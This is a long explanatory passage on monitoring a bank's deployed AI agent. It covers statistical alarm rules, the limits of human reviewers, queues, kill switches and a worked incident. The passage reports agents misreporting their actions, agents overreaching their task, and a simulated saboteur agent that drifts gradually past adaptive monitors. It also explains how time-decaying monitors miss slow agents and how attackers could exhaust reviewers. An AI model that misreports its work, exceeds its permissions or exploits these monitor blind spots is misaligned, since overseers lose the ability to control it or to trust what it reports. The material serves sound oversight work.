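The weekly number of confirmed flags needs a lower limit too. If staff confirm fewer than about 53, the agent may have improved, or an update may have broken the check. The bank still needs the random sample to find harm that the check doesn't detect.

### Adding up the evidence week by week

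A deployer that can't read every flag can learn more from a small sample by adding up results over several weeks. Suppose the bank's staff find 4, 5, 3 and 6 harmful conversations in four consecutive weeks. No week reaches the threshold of seven, but the total is 18, and the bank expected eight. Chance alone would produce a total that high in fewer than one in 500 four-week periods.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, that Dubey applied to the steps of a single run also works on weekly counts:

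S = max(0, previous S + count − k)

The value k lies between the normal count and the count the bank wants to detect. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the standard formula, which is the difference between the two counts divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. For a rise from two to four, k is 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9. With an alarm level of 5, the four weeks look like this:

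| Week | Count | Calculation | S |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.1 + 5 − 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 + 3 − 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.3 + 6 − 2.9 | 6.4: alarm |

A normal week with two cases lowers S by 0.9. S can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later problem. On average, this rule detects a doubling after about five weeks instead of nine, with a false alarm roughly every three and a half years instead of every four.

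The bank sets the alarm level by simulation, a method that *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes for hospitals. A computer simulates thousands of years of cases at the baseline rate, calculates the cumulative sum for each year without any alarm, and records its highest value. If the bank accepts a false alarm in 5% of normal years, it chooses the level that only 5% of the simulated years exceed. About a quarter of normal years would exceed a level of 5. Each extra point roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds a little under a week to the wait for a real alarm, so a level of 8 would cut false alarms to about one year in 30 but take about eight weeks to detect a doubling of the baseline rate.

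Real hospital records provide some evidence at rates close to the bank's. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used data from a Bristol maternity unit where 0.44% of babies were in poor condition five minutes after birth. For first-time mothers the baseline was 0.60%, and the chart was designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds. At the alarm level they chose, it would on average raise a false alarm every 1,730 births and detect the rise after 710. A higher level would have increased these averages to 4,420 and 1,300. Applied to the 2005 records, the chart signalled at the 755th and 1,387th births to first-time mothers. The rate for all the births monitored that year was 0.67%. The test was retrospective, so nobody knows whether acting on the alarms would have helped. Sibanda and Sibanda also caution that an alarm doesn't prove that care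 has worsened, and that the first step is to check the data.

These calculations assume that the bank knows its baseline. If staff found 26 harmful conversations in 13 weekly samples, the estimate is two a week, but the true average could be as high as 2.9. At that average, a limit of seven would raise a false alarm every 35 weeks instead of every four years. When Heidema and colleagues simulated charts with estimated baselines, without allowing for error in the estimates, 40% to 60% of the charts gave false alarms more often than intended. Their correction raises the alarm level when the baseline rests on little data. On records of travellers infected with chikungunya, a version that also used expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

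### Why daily significance tests mislead

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. A dashboard that repeats the test every morning is much more likely to raise one. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, the overall false alarm rate rises to 14% after five tests on accumulating data, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who never stops testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

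Tests that are valid at any stopping time avoid this. The bank starts with an evidence score of 1. Each week it multiplies the score by the probability of that week's count if harm had doubled, divided by the probability of the same count if harm hadn't changed. A week with two cases multiplies the score by 0.54, and a week with four multiplies it by 2.2. If harm hasn't changed, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the bank can check it as often as it likes. With weekly counts of 4, 5, 3 and 6, the score first passes 20 in week four, when it reaches 88.

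*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared an ordinary test with an anytime-valid one on simulated surveys with no true effect. Both tests ran after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The ordinary test wrongly detected an effect in about 35% of simulations, and the anytime-valid test did so in fewer than 5%.

The cumulative sum S is the evidence score on a logarithmic scale, with each point representing a doubling, except that S can't fall below zero. The evidence score has no such floor, so 26 normal weeks would shrink it so far that a later doubling of harm would take about six months to detect. An anytime-valid test therefore suits a question with a clear starting date, such as whether a new prompt is worse than the old one. For monitoring with no end date, the cumulative sum is usually better, although it will eventually produce a false alarm.

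The same problem affects a method that combines a tolerance with an anytime-valid guarantee. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference to a running average of errors. The monitor raises an alarm when the lowest plausible average error since monitoring began exceeds the highest plausible baseline plus the tolerance. If the bank set a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points above its 0.2% baseline, and harm doubled after 26 normal weeks, the average would take another 26 weeks just to reach 0.3%, so the bank would need to restart the average regularly.

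If a trial has a fixed end, the bank can do better by planning in advance when to check the results. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues at Meta, 2026) argues that always-valid tests are too cautious when a team must decide by a deadline, because they reserve part of the permitted error for checks after the deadline that will never happen. The alternative sets a separate boundary for each planned check. Applied to about 2,000 past online experiments, it cut the average length from 14 days to eight while keeping false positives near the chosen rate. For a four-week trial of a new prompt, the bank could plan four weekly checks.

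### Monitors tuned to clock time

Some monitors let old evidence fade over time, for example by halving a running total every few minutes. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, argues that such a total can't show when an agent gets into trouble. If the agent acts quickly, evidence arrives faster than it fades and the alarm stays on. If the agent acts slowly, the evidence fades before it can add up and the alarm never sounds.

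Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a coding agent, keeping the actions the same but varying the gaps between them. The monitor's total decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. With gaps of up to one second, the total crossed the threshold and stayed above it in all 20 runs. It crossed in only one run with gaps of 60 seconds, and in none with gaps of 150 seconds or more. A cumulative sum that subtracts a fixed amount per action gave the same alarms whatever the gap.

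The arithmetic is convincing, but the evidence about live agents is thin. The main experiment used artificial gaps, and Modgil measured real ones, with a median of 1.5 seconds, only for a small model working on small projects. In a corrected version, Modgil withdrew the claim that coding agents in general work fast enough to keep the alarm on, because a later comparison found a slower agent whose monitor collected too little evidence. Modgil also tried an alarm that sounds only when the total first crosses the threshold and resets once the total has fallen well below it. This alarm sounded at most three times per run, but it still didn't match the moments when people thought someone should step in.

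At the bank, an agent may wait ten minutes for a clerk to approve a repayment plan. With a half-life of 150 seconds, only a sixteenth of the earlier evidence would remain when the conversation resumed. Totals across conversations have a similar problem when traffic changes. If the bank halves its flag total every 24 hours, twice as many conversations will eventually produce twice the total at the same rate of harm. The bank can avoid both problems by reducing the weight of old evidence with each new action or conversation instead of with time.

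### What breaks the limits

The formulas treat conversations as independent, but harmful ones often come in clusters. A customer may return three times about the same refused refund, or one faulty rule may affect hundreds of people in the same week. Perini and colleagues found that treating consecutive days as independent inflates false alarms because many of the same users appear on both. They convert the days into an effective number of independent days. For example, if every pair of days had a correlation of 0.3, seven days would count as only 2.5 independent days.

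If the bank's weekly flag count has a standard deviation of 48 instead of 24, the limit of 651 will produce a false alarm about every 15 weeks instead of less than once in ten years. The bank should therefore measure the variation across its own past weeks rather than rely on the square root. It can also count each affected customer once, however many times they write.

A model update reaches every customer at once. If it raises harm to 2%, about 140 people will be harmed on the first day and 1,000 by the end of the week, so after an update the bank should count confirmed flags daily rather than weekly. It normally expects about 11 a day, and at 2% there would be more than 110. For a smaller change, it could keep half the traffic on the old version for a week. Each half would normally produce 40 confirmed flags, so a doubling of harm would produce 80 in the updated half. Xie (2026), in *Sequential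 Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that when an alarm indicates a new pattern of behaviour, the bank may need to suspend limits calibrated on the old one and rebuild them.

Comparing two versions in the same week also removes seasonal effects. During the January surge in repayment plans, for example, staff would confirm about 110 harmful conversations a week, above the limit of 107. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, lists separating genuine shifts from seasonal ones as a remaining difficulty. The bank can calculate an expected count for each kind of request and monitor how far the actual count differs from it. It should not adjust the tolerance for the season, because an unaffordable plan harms a customer just as much in January.

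A baseline that updates itself can hide slow deterioration. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a group of agents that learned from one another. Fixed limits raised alarms about legitimate learning. Limits based on the previous 200 steps adapted to that learning, but they also adapted to a saboteur that turned bad gradually over 800 steps, and mostly missed it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this tradeoff between accommodating legitimate learning and detecting gradual sabotage.

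If harm at the bank grew by 1% a week, it would double in 70 weeks but never be more than about 7% above the average of the previous 13 weeks. A fixed tolerance protects against such gradual growth, provided that staff change it only by an explicit decision. The bank can let its control limits follow the recent past as long as it also compares each week's rate with the fixed 0.4%.

### Small groups and many measures

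Vulnerable customers account for 40 of the bank's 100 harmful conversations. If that number doubled and the number for everyone else stayed the same, confirmed flags would rise from 80 to 112 and cross the overall limit in about two-thirds of weeks. A separate limit for vulnerable customers, with a baseline of 32 confirmed flags, would detect the increase in 96% of weeks.

The tolerance also needs to be divided among customer groups. If all the extra harm fell on vulnerable customers, 2.8% of their conversations would be harmful by the time the overall rate reached 0.4%.

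If the bank divides vulnerable customers into four equal groups with eight confirmed flags each, a doubling in one group triggers that group's alarm in only 43% of weeks. For a group with one confirmed flag a week, the alarm takes about 19 weeks on average. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most charts for hospitals that treated about seven relevant patients a year gave no alarm during a full year of worse care. For groups this small, the bank can have staff read every conversation or combine groups that face similar risks.

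Each added limit also adds false alarms. Suppose the bank tracks 40 independent measures, each with a false alarm every four years. There would then be at least one false alarm in about 17% of weeks. To keep false alarms to one a year across all 40, the bank would have to raise the limit on a sample of 1,000 from seven harmful conversations to nine, and the average time to detect a doubling in the rate of harmful conversations would grow from nine weeks to 47. It is better to let three or four measures of harm trigger a suspension and use the others to help find the cause. The bank should choose those few before it sees the data, since someone who picks the most alarming of 40 charts afterwards will usually find one that seems to show a problem.

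### When one case is enough

Some harms are so serious that the bank shouldn't wait for a rate to change. If the agent gives a stranger access to a customer's account, the threshold should stay at one confirmed case, as in the first live trial. Whatever allowed the first case may allow another within minutes, and the bank could detect a change in the rate only after more customers were harmed.

The bank has to confirm the case before stopping the agent, because a check with a 1% false positive rate would otherwise stop it hundreds of times a week. An exact test can confirm the case immediately, for example by comparing the address that received a reset link with the one on file. If a person has to confirm it, the bank can suspend the tool involved during the review.

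A one-case threshold works only for a short list of harms that should never happen. The bank's agent seriously harms 100 customers a week, or one every hour and 40 minutes, so applying the threshold to all serious harm would mean not running the agent. Some people would defend that decision, but the bank should make it before launch, when it sets the tolerance. For harms on the short list, the bank should also count attempts that its software blocked. If blocked requests for reset links to unknown addresses jump from two a week to 60, the bank has a reason to investigate before one succeeds.

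## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a member of staff to confirm a flag, approve a plan or pick up a conversation. These jobs need different amounts of time, information and authority:

| | Approving an action beforehand | Reviewing a flag afterwards | Taking over a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes, while the customer waits | Hours or days, but much less for a possible account takeover | A start within minutes, then as long as the customer needs |
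| Information | The exact action, what she asked for, and what it will do to her finances | The whole conversation, the account, and what happened next | What she wants, and what the agent has already done or promised |
| Authority | To refuse or change the action | To repay her and report a fault that may affect others | To decide anything the agent could, and some things it couldn't |

Deployers can easily neglect to give reviewers enough authority. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) asks whether a person can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. The ICO found hiring managers who read the high-scoring applications but only glanced at low-scoring ones before rejecting them. It treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a person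 clicked the button. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the ICO also expects reviewers, in its draft guidance, to understand the system's limitations and consider the relevant data, so a clerk who clicks through repayment plans at the end of a shift would not meet that standard.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, lists what staff should pass on at the end of a shift: a summary, the current status, the next action, any obstacles and the policy limits that apply. The same list suits a handover from an agent to a clerk who takes over a conversation. Software should add the completed actions from the tool-call record, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

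### Anthropic's test of human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people decide whether to approve an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

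Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures also give the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the two would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still let 11% through. The testers refused only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so its misses seem to have been harder for people too.

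Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to them. Some of the drop may instead occur because testers who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

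In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed.

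Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The 13.6% figure is a poor predictor of how bank staff would perform. The testers had no code of their own at risk, while a clerk who approves repayment plans has training and is responsible for the result. Coding commands are also harder to read than a list of someone's bills. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the experiment tested only dangerous commands, so it doesn't compare how often people and the classifier stop harmless ones. Still, the result is bad enough that a bank shouldn't count an approval step as a control until it has measured how much its own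 staff catch.

### Whether asking less often helps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently pay more attention to a plan, which arrives less often and describes a whole piece of work. They may also reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they would notice more danger in a plan.

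Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust. A bank whose clerks approve more of an agent's plans each month therefore can't conclude that the plans are getting better.

An experiment on everyday tasks found no evidence that people judge an agent's actions better when asked about fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on all 18 actions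 approved these seven 40.3% of the time. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked people about the other ten. This group approved the seven 46.1% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance.

A third group set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me", received 10.9 prompts on average, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, and some participants may have welcomed the extra help. Most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

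### What the reviewer sees

Better information helps more reliably, although it takes time to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In one, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices, then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

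| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

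Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from rearranging it could be due to chance. Prompts often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. The equivalent at the bank would be a prompt that reads "Set up plan: 12 × £85". The clerk also needs the customer's income, her bills, any debts she mentioned, and what she would have left each month.

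Reviewers also miss a larger share of harm when it is rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. About one in seven of the bank's flagged conversations is harmful, compared with one in 500 in a random sample, so staff are likely to miss a larger share of the harm in the random sample. If they recognised only 70% of it, a true rate of 0.2% would be measured as 0.14%.

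A check's verdict can also mislead the person reviewing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Large errors don't necessarily stand out. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations changed 64% of those with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest.

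Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. The bank could do this by mixing its 579 flagged conversations with the 1,000 unflagged ones it reads each week, without telling reviewers which were flagged. But reviewers might miss more harmful conversations in the mixed pile, because only about 5% of it would be harmful, compared with 14% of the flags. The bank could compare the two arrangements in a trial.

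### When flags exceed the hours available

If reading a conversation takes five minutes and recording a decision takes one more, the bank's options need these hours:

| Conversations to review each week | Number | Hours | Reviewers, at 30 hours each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All flags | 579 | 58 | 2 |
| A 2% sample | 1,000 | 100 | 3 to 4 |
| Everything | 50,000 | 5,000 | 167 |

Reviewer capacity limits how sensitive a check can usefully be. Suppose the bank has two reviewers and lowers the check's cut-off, raising recall from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. The check now flags 90 harmful conversations and 1,497 harmless ones, which would take 159 hours to review. If the reviewers still read 579 flags, chosen at random, they find 33 harmful conversations instead of 80. If they start with the highest scores, they read roughly the same flags as before and find the same 80.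 Either way, the bank gains nothing from the lower cut-off until it hires more reviewers.

If every flag stayed in the queue, the backlog would grow by about 1,000 a week, and after a month a new flag would wait seven weeks for review. To keep up, reviewers would have to spend only about two minutes on each conversation.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and becomes less reliable after that. When software sent all 125 proposed actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42% when the software sent only 64% of the actions, even though it approved some dangerous ones itself. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so a bank can't use it to find its own reviewers' limit.

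An attacker could also tire reviewers deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A fraudster might send the bank hundreds of odd but harmless requests before the fraudulent one. Reviewers are less exposed to this if they work through the queue in order of possible loss rather than arrival time.

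Live approval also needs spare capacity, because customers don't arrive evenly. If staff approve all 500 weekly repayment plans over 60 opening hours, about eight plans arrive each hour, and a clerk who takes six minutes on average can handle ten. But if requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 30 minutes before the clerk starts. A second clerk cuts that to just over a minute. In January, when requests for plans triple, the bank would need at least three clerks just to keep up.

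### Testing reviewers with planted cases

Airports test baggage screeners with a method a bank could copy. Software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns and bombs into scans of real bags, records whether the screener spots them, and gives feedback. Screeners also see threats more often as a result. At one European airport, they found 88% of the planted threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

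Planted cases have to be convincing. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of these images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In interviews, screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse. Someone who learns to spot fakes can score well without getting better at finding real threats. The bank should therefore adapt harmful conversations from its own past, change the names and amounts, and create matching account records. It should also plant harmless conversations, because a reviewer who confirmed every flag would otherwise get a perfect score. In live approval, the payment software must discard a planted action even if the clerk approves it.

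Checking ten planted harmful conversations each per week would take the two reviewers two hours in total. A reviewer who catches eight of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from 49% to 94%, so one week's result means little. Catching 80 of 100 over ten weeks would narrow the range to 71–87%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a sensible response to one miss, but retraining should wait for more data.

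The bank also needs these results to interpret its weekly count of confirmed flags. Suppose the number of harmful flagged conversations rises from 80 to 120, but tired reviewers recognise only 60% of them. They would confirm 72, fewer than alert reviewers confirm in a normal week, so the count would not show the increase in harm.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, and whether they stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. They caution that this is workplace surveillance and that people can game it. A clerk who knows that the bank times reviews can leave the screen open. The bank will probably learn more if it uses the data to plan breaks and shifts but not to decide pay.

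### When agents decide for themselves to hand over

The number of staff needed depends largely on how often the agent transfers customers to a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. A separate language model looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and directs those customers to a more suitable route, such as a specialist phone line. In tests with set trigger phrases, its precision and recall both exceeded 90%.

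That is a good result, but at 90% recall the invented bank could still miss 500 handovers a week among its 5,000 conversations with vulnerable customers. Real customers may also mention an illness or a bereavement less directly than a trigger phrase. NatWest's safeguards block messages that aren't in English, so a bank that copies the design must give customers who write in other languages another way to get help.

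Other agents decide for themselves when to hand a case to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on predictions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking. Each model received the details of a case and was told how accurate a simple statistical rule was for such cases, for example 91%. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand over the case.

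The cost rule for stopping an action applies here too. If a handover costs the bank £5 and an error costs £20, the agent should hand over whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it hands over half the time:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
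| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |

A deployer can't predict the threshold from a model's size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano come from the same family but differ by 38 percentage points, and GPT-5-mini, the larger of the two, is less cautious. The larger Qwen model, however, is more cautious than the smaller one.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. They were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and case type studied. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but these averages hide errors in both directions. The model underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

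Telling a model the penalties for errors and handovers can correct much of this, especially if the model also reasons before choosing. When the penalty for an error was four times that for a handover, Qwen3.5-9B made the choice with the lower expected penalty 62% of the time. Stating the penalties alone raised that to 64%, and adding reasoning raised it to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, stating the penalties and adding reasoning raised it from 65% to 87%. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the penalty calculation brought it to nearly 100%, even on a film recommendation task it hadn't trained on.

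The trained model still needed someone to supply the prediction's likely accuracy. Without that figure it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and with the same four-to-one costs it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the calculation but not how to estimate its own accuracy. A bank's agent will rarely receive such a figure for one customer's late fee. The study also used older models and simple two-way choices, so its exact thresholds won't apply to a current agent.

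A deployer therefore has to test handover behaviour for each model it uses, with its own instructions and kinds of request. The bank could take 400 past conversations, half of which its staff judged to need a person, and run the agent on each several times. It should count missed and needless handovers separately for each permission, and repeat the test before any change of model. If a new model transferred 35% of customers instead of 20%, staff would take over 7,500 more conversations each week, which is 750 hours of work at six minutes each. A fall to 10% would reduce their workload, but it could also mean that the agent had stopped transferring people who needed help.

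## What to do when a threshold is crossed

Partnership on AI describes two responses to a detected failure: the monitoring software halts the agent or passes the case to a person. The invented bank needs more options, because most faults affect one task, and switching off the agent would also stop the tasks it does well. From mildest to strongest, the bank can do the following:

| Intervention | Trigger | Who or what may order it | How fast it acts | Cost to customers |
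|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | It breaks a fixed rule or scores above the threshold | Software | Before the action takes effect | One customer waits for a clerk |
| Hand over to a person | The customer asks, seems vulnerable, or has had several actions held | Software, the agent or the customer | Seconds, plus the queue | A wait, and perhaps explaining everything again |
| Withdraw one permission | A harm rate reaches its stop level, or staff confirm one case of a harm that should never happen | Duty manager, or software after an exact test | Under a minute | For repayment plans, 500 people a week wait for staff |
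| Return to an earlier version | Harm rises after a change | Duty manager and an engineer | About ten minutes | Old faults come back |
| Limit the agent to some customers | The harm is concentrated in one group | The person who accepted the risk | About an hour | The excluded group has to queue |
| Switch it off | Nobody can tell which part is at fault | Any duty manager, alone | Under a minute | Up to 40,000 people a week need another way to get help |

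Software can trigger the mild steps on one unconfirmed flag, because a mistake delays only one customer. A person should normally confirm the harm before the stronger steps.

Stopping the agent should also be easier than restarting it. A duty manager should be able to switch it off at any hour without asking anyone, and without being blamed if the alarm was false. Only the person who accepted the risk should be able to switch it back on.

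### When stopping does harm

The bank's agent sets up a repayment plan by cancelling the customer's usual card payment and then scheduling the instalments. If someone switches the agent off between those two steps, the customer has no payment scheduled and may get a late fee. The payment software should therefore complete both steps or reverse the first. The bank also needs a list of every conversation that was open when the agent stopped, so staff can finish them.

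For some faults, such as wrongly refusing refunds, the bank can reasonably let open conversations finish and block only new ones, but if strangers are getting into accounts, it has to end all conversations immediately.

The queue created by switching off the agent is a bigger problem. The agent normally handles 40,000 conversations a week without transferring them to staff. At six minutes each, staff would need 4,000 extra hours a week to handle them, or about 133 more people, and no bank keeps that many in reserve. If 1% of those customers paid a bill late because nobody answered, switching off the agent would harm 400 people a week, twice the bank's tolerance of 200. A slight breach of the tolerance is therefore a poor reason to switch the agent off completely.

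A fallback reduces this harm. The bank could keep a web form for changing payment dates and let software with fixed rules continue refunding standard late fees. It could waive late fees for anyone who tried to get in touch during the outage. Staff would then have time for people who report fraud or can't pay their bills. The bank would need about eight trained clerks for repayment plans alone, if each plan takes half an hour.

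### Lessons from algorithmic trading

Trading firms have faced this problem for longer than banks that use AI agents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders ("kill functionality"). The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of an event. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut down automatically and stay off until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

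The regulation also requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions left open.

Knight Capital, a US broker, lacked much of this on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC, the US markets regulator, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that an obsolete program on that server kept trading on customers' orders after they had been filled. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

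Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the obsolete program there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

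The bank can copy these controls for tool calls. A refund has an amount, a recipient and a time, just as a trading order has a price and a quantity. The agent decides roughly 36 refund requests an hour on average, so the payment software could disable the refund tool after 150 refunds in an hour and wait for a manager.

The comparison with trading fails for conversations. Software can detect within seconds that a firm holds too many shares, but a repayment plan of 12 instalments of £85 looks the same whether or not the customer can afford it. The evidence may be one sentence about a loan from the customer's brother, or a question the agent never asked, and a five-second alert can't catch either. Cancelling an unexecuted order also leaves the firm where it was, while a customer whose conversation stops halfway still has a bill to pay.

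### An incident, hour by hour

On Tuesday at 08:00, the bank replaces prompt 41 with prompt 42, which adds one sentence to shorten conversations: "Do not ask customers for figures the bank already holds." The agent now fills in the affordability form from the salaries and regular payments in the bank's records and stops asking about other debts. The forms look complete, but they make customers look better off, so fewer plans go to the clerks, who must approve any plan that leaves a customer with little money.

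By 06:00 on Wednesday, the agent has set up 75 repayment plans. The overnight check flags 21 of the conversations that led to them, compared with about three on a normal day. Nobody has confirmed any harm yet, but the software starts holding every new plan for a clerk's approval and calls the duty manager. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, because few people ask for a plan at dawn and those who do can wait.

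The duty manager starts reading conversations at 07:00, beginning with the highest scores. By 08:00, the manager has found that nine of the first ten are harmful. The stop level for repayment plans is eight confirmed cases in a day, so the manager withdraws the agent's permission to create them. The payment software then rejects any new plan from the agent, including in conversations that began earlier. Customers who ask for a plan get a call from a clerk the same day.

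At 09:00 the bank pauses the instalments on all 75 plans and stops the credit-record marks before they reach other lenders. Two customers have already paid their first instalment that morning, and the bank refunds them.

Staff then search the logs for everyone the fault could have affected. They find all 75 plans made under prompt 42, not only the 21 that were flagged. They also find 18 customers who asked about a plan but left without one, perhaps because the instalments were too high. The new sentence could have affected other tasks too, so staff read 60 of the roughly 520 payment-date changes made under prompt 42. They find no harm, but about 5% of the changes could still be wrong, so the bank asks all of these customers to check their new date.

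By 11:00 the engineers have replayed 40 of the conversations with both prompts. The agent asks about other debts in 38 of them with prompt 41 but in only three with prompt 42, so they return the whole agent to prompt 41. Doing this at 08:00 would also have worked, but nobody knew then that the prompt was the cause. It could have been an error in the salary data or an update to the model, and withdrawing the permission protected customers whatever the cause. Knight's staff made things worse by undoing a change before they understood the fault.

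Over the next week, clerks phone the 75 customers and ask the question the agent skipped. They reach 70, and 30 of them cannot afford their instalments. The check had flagged only 20 of those 30. The other ten had never mentioned a debt because the agent hadn't asked, so searching only the flagged conversations would have missed a third of the customers known to be harmed. The bank writes to the five who don't answer and keeps their instalments paused. The clerks also call the 18 who left without a plan.

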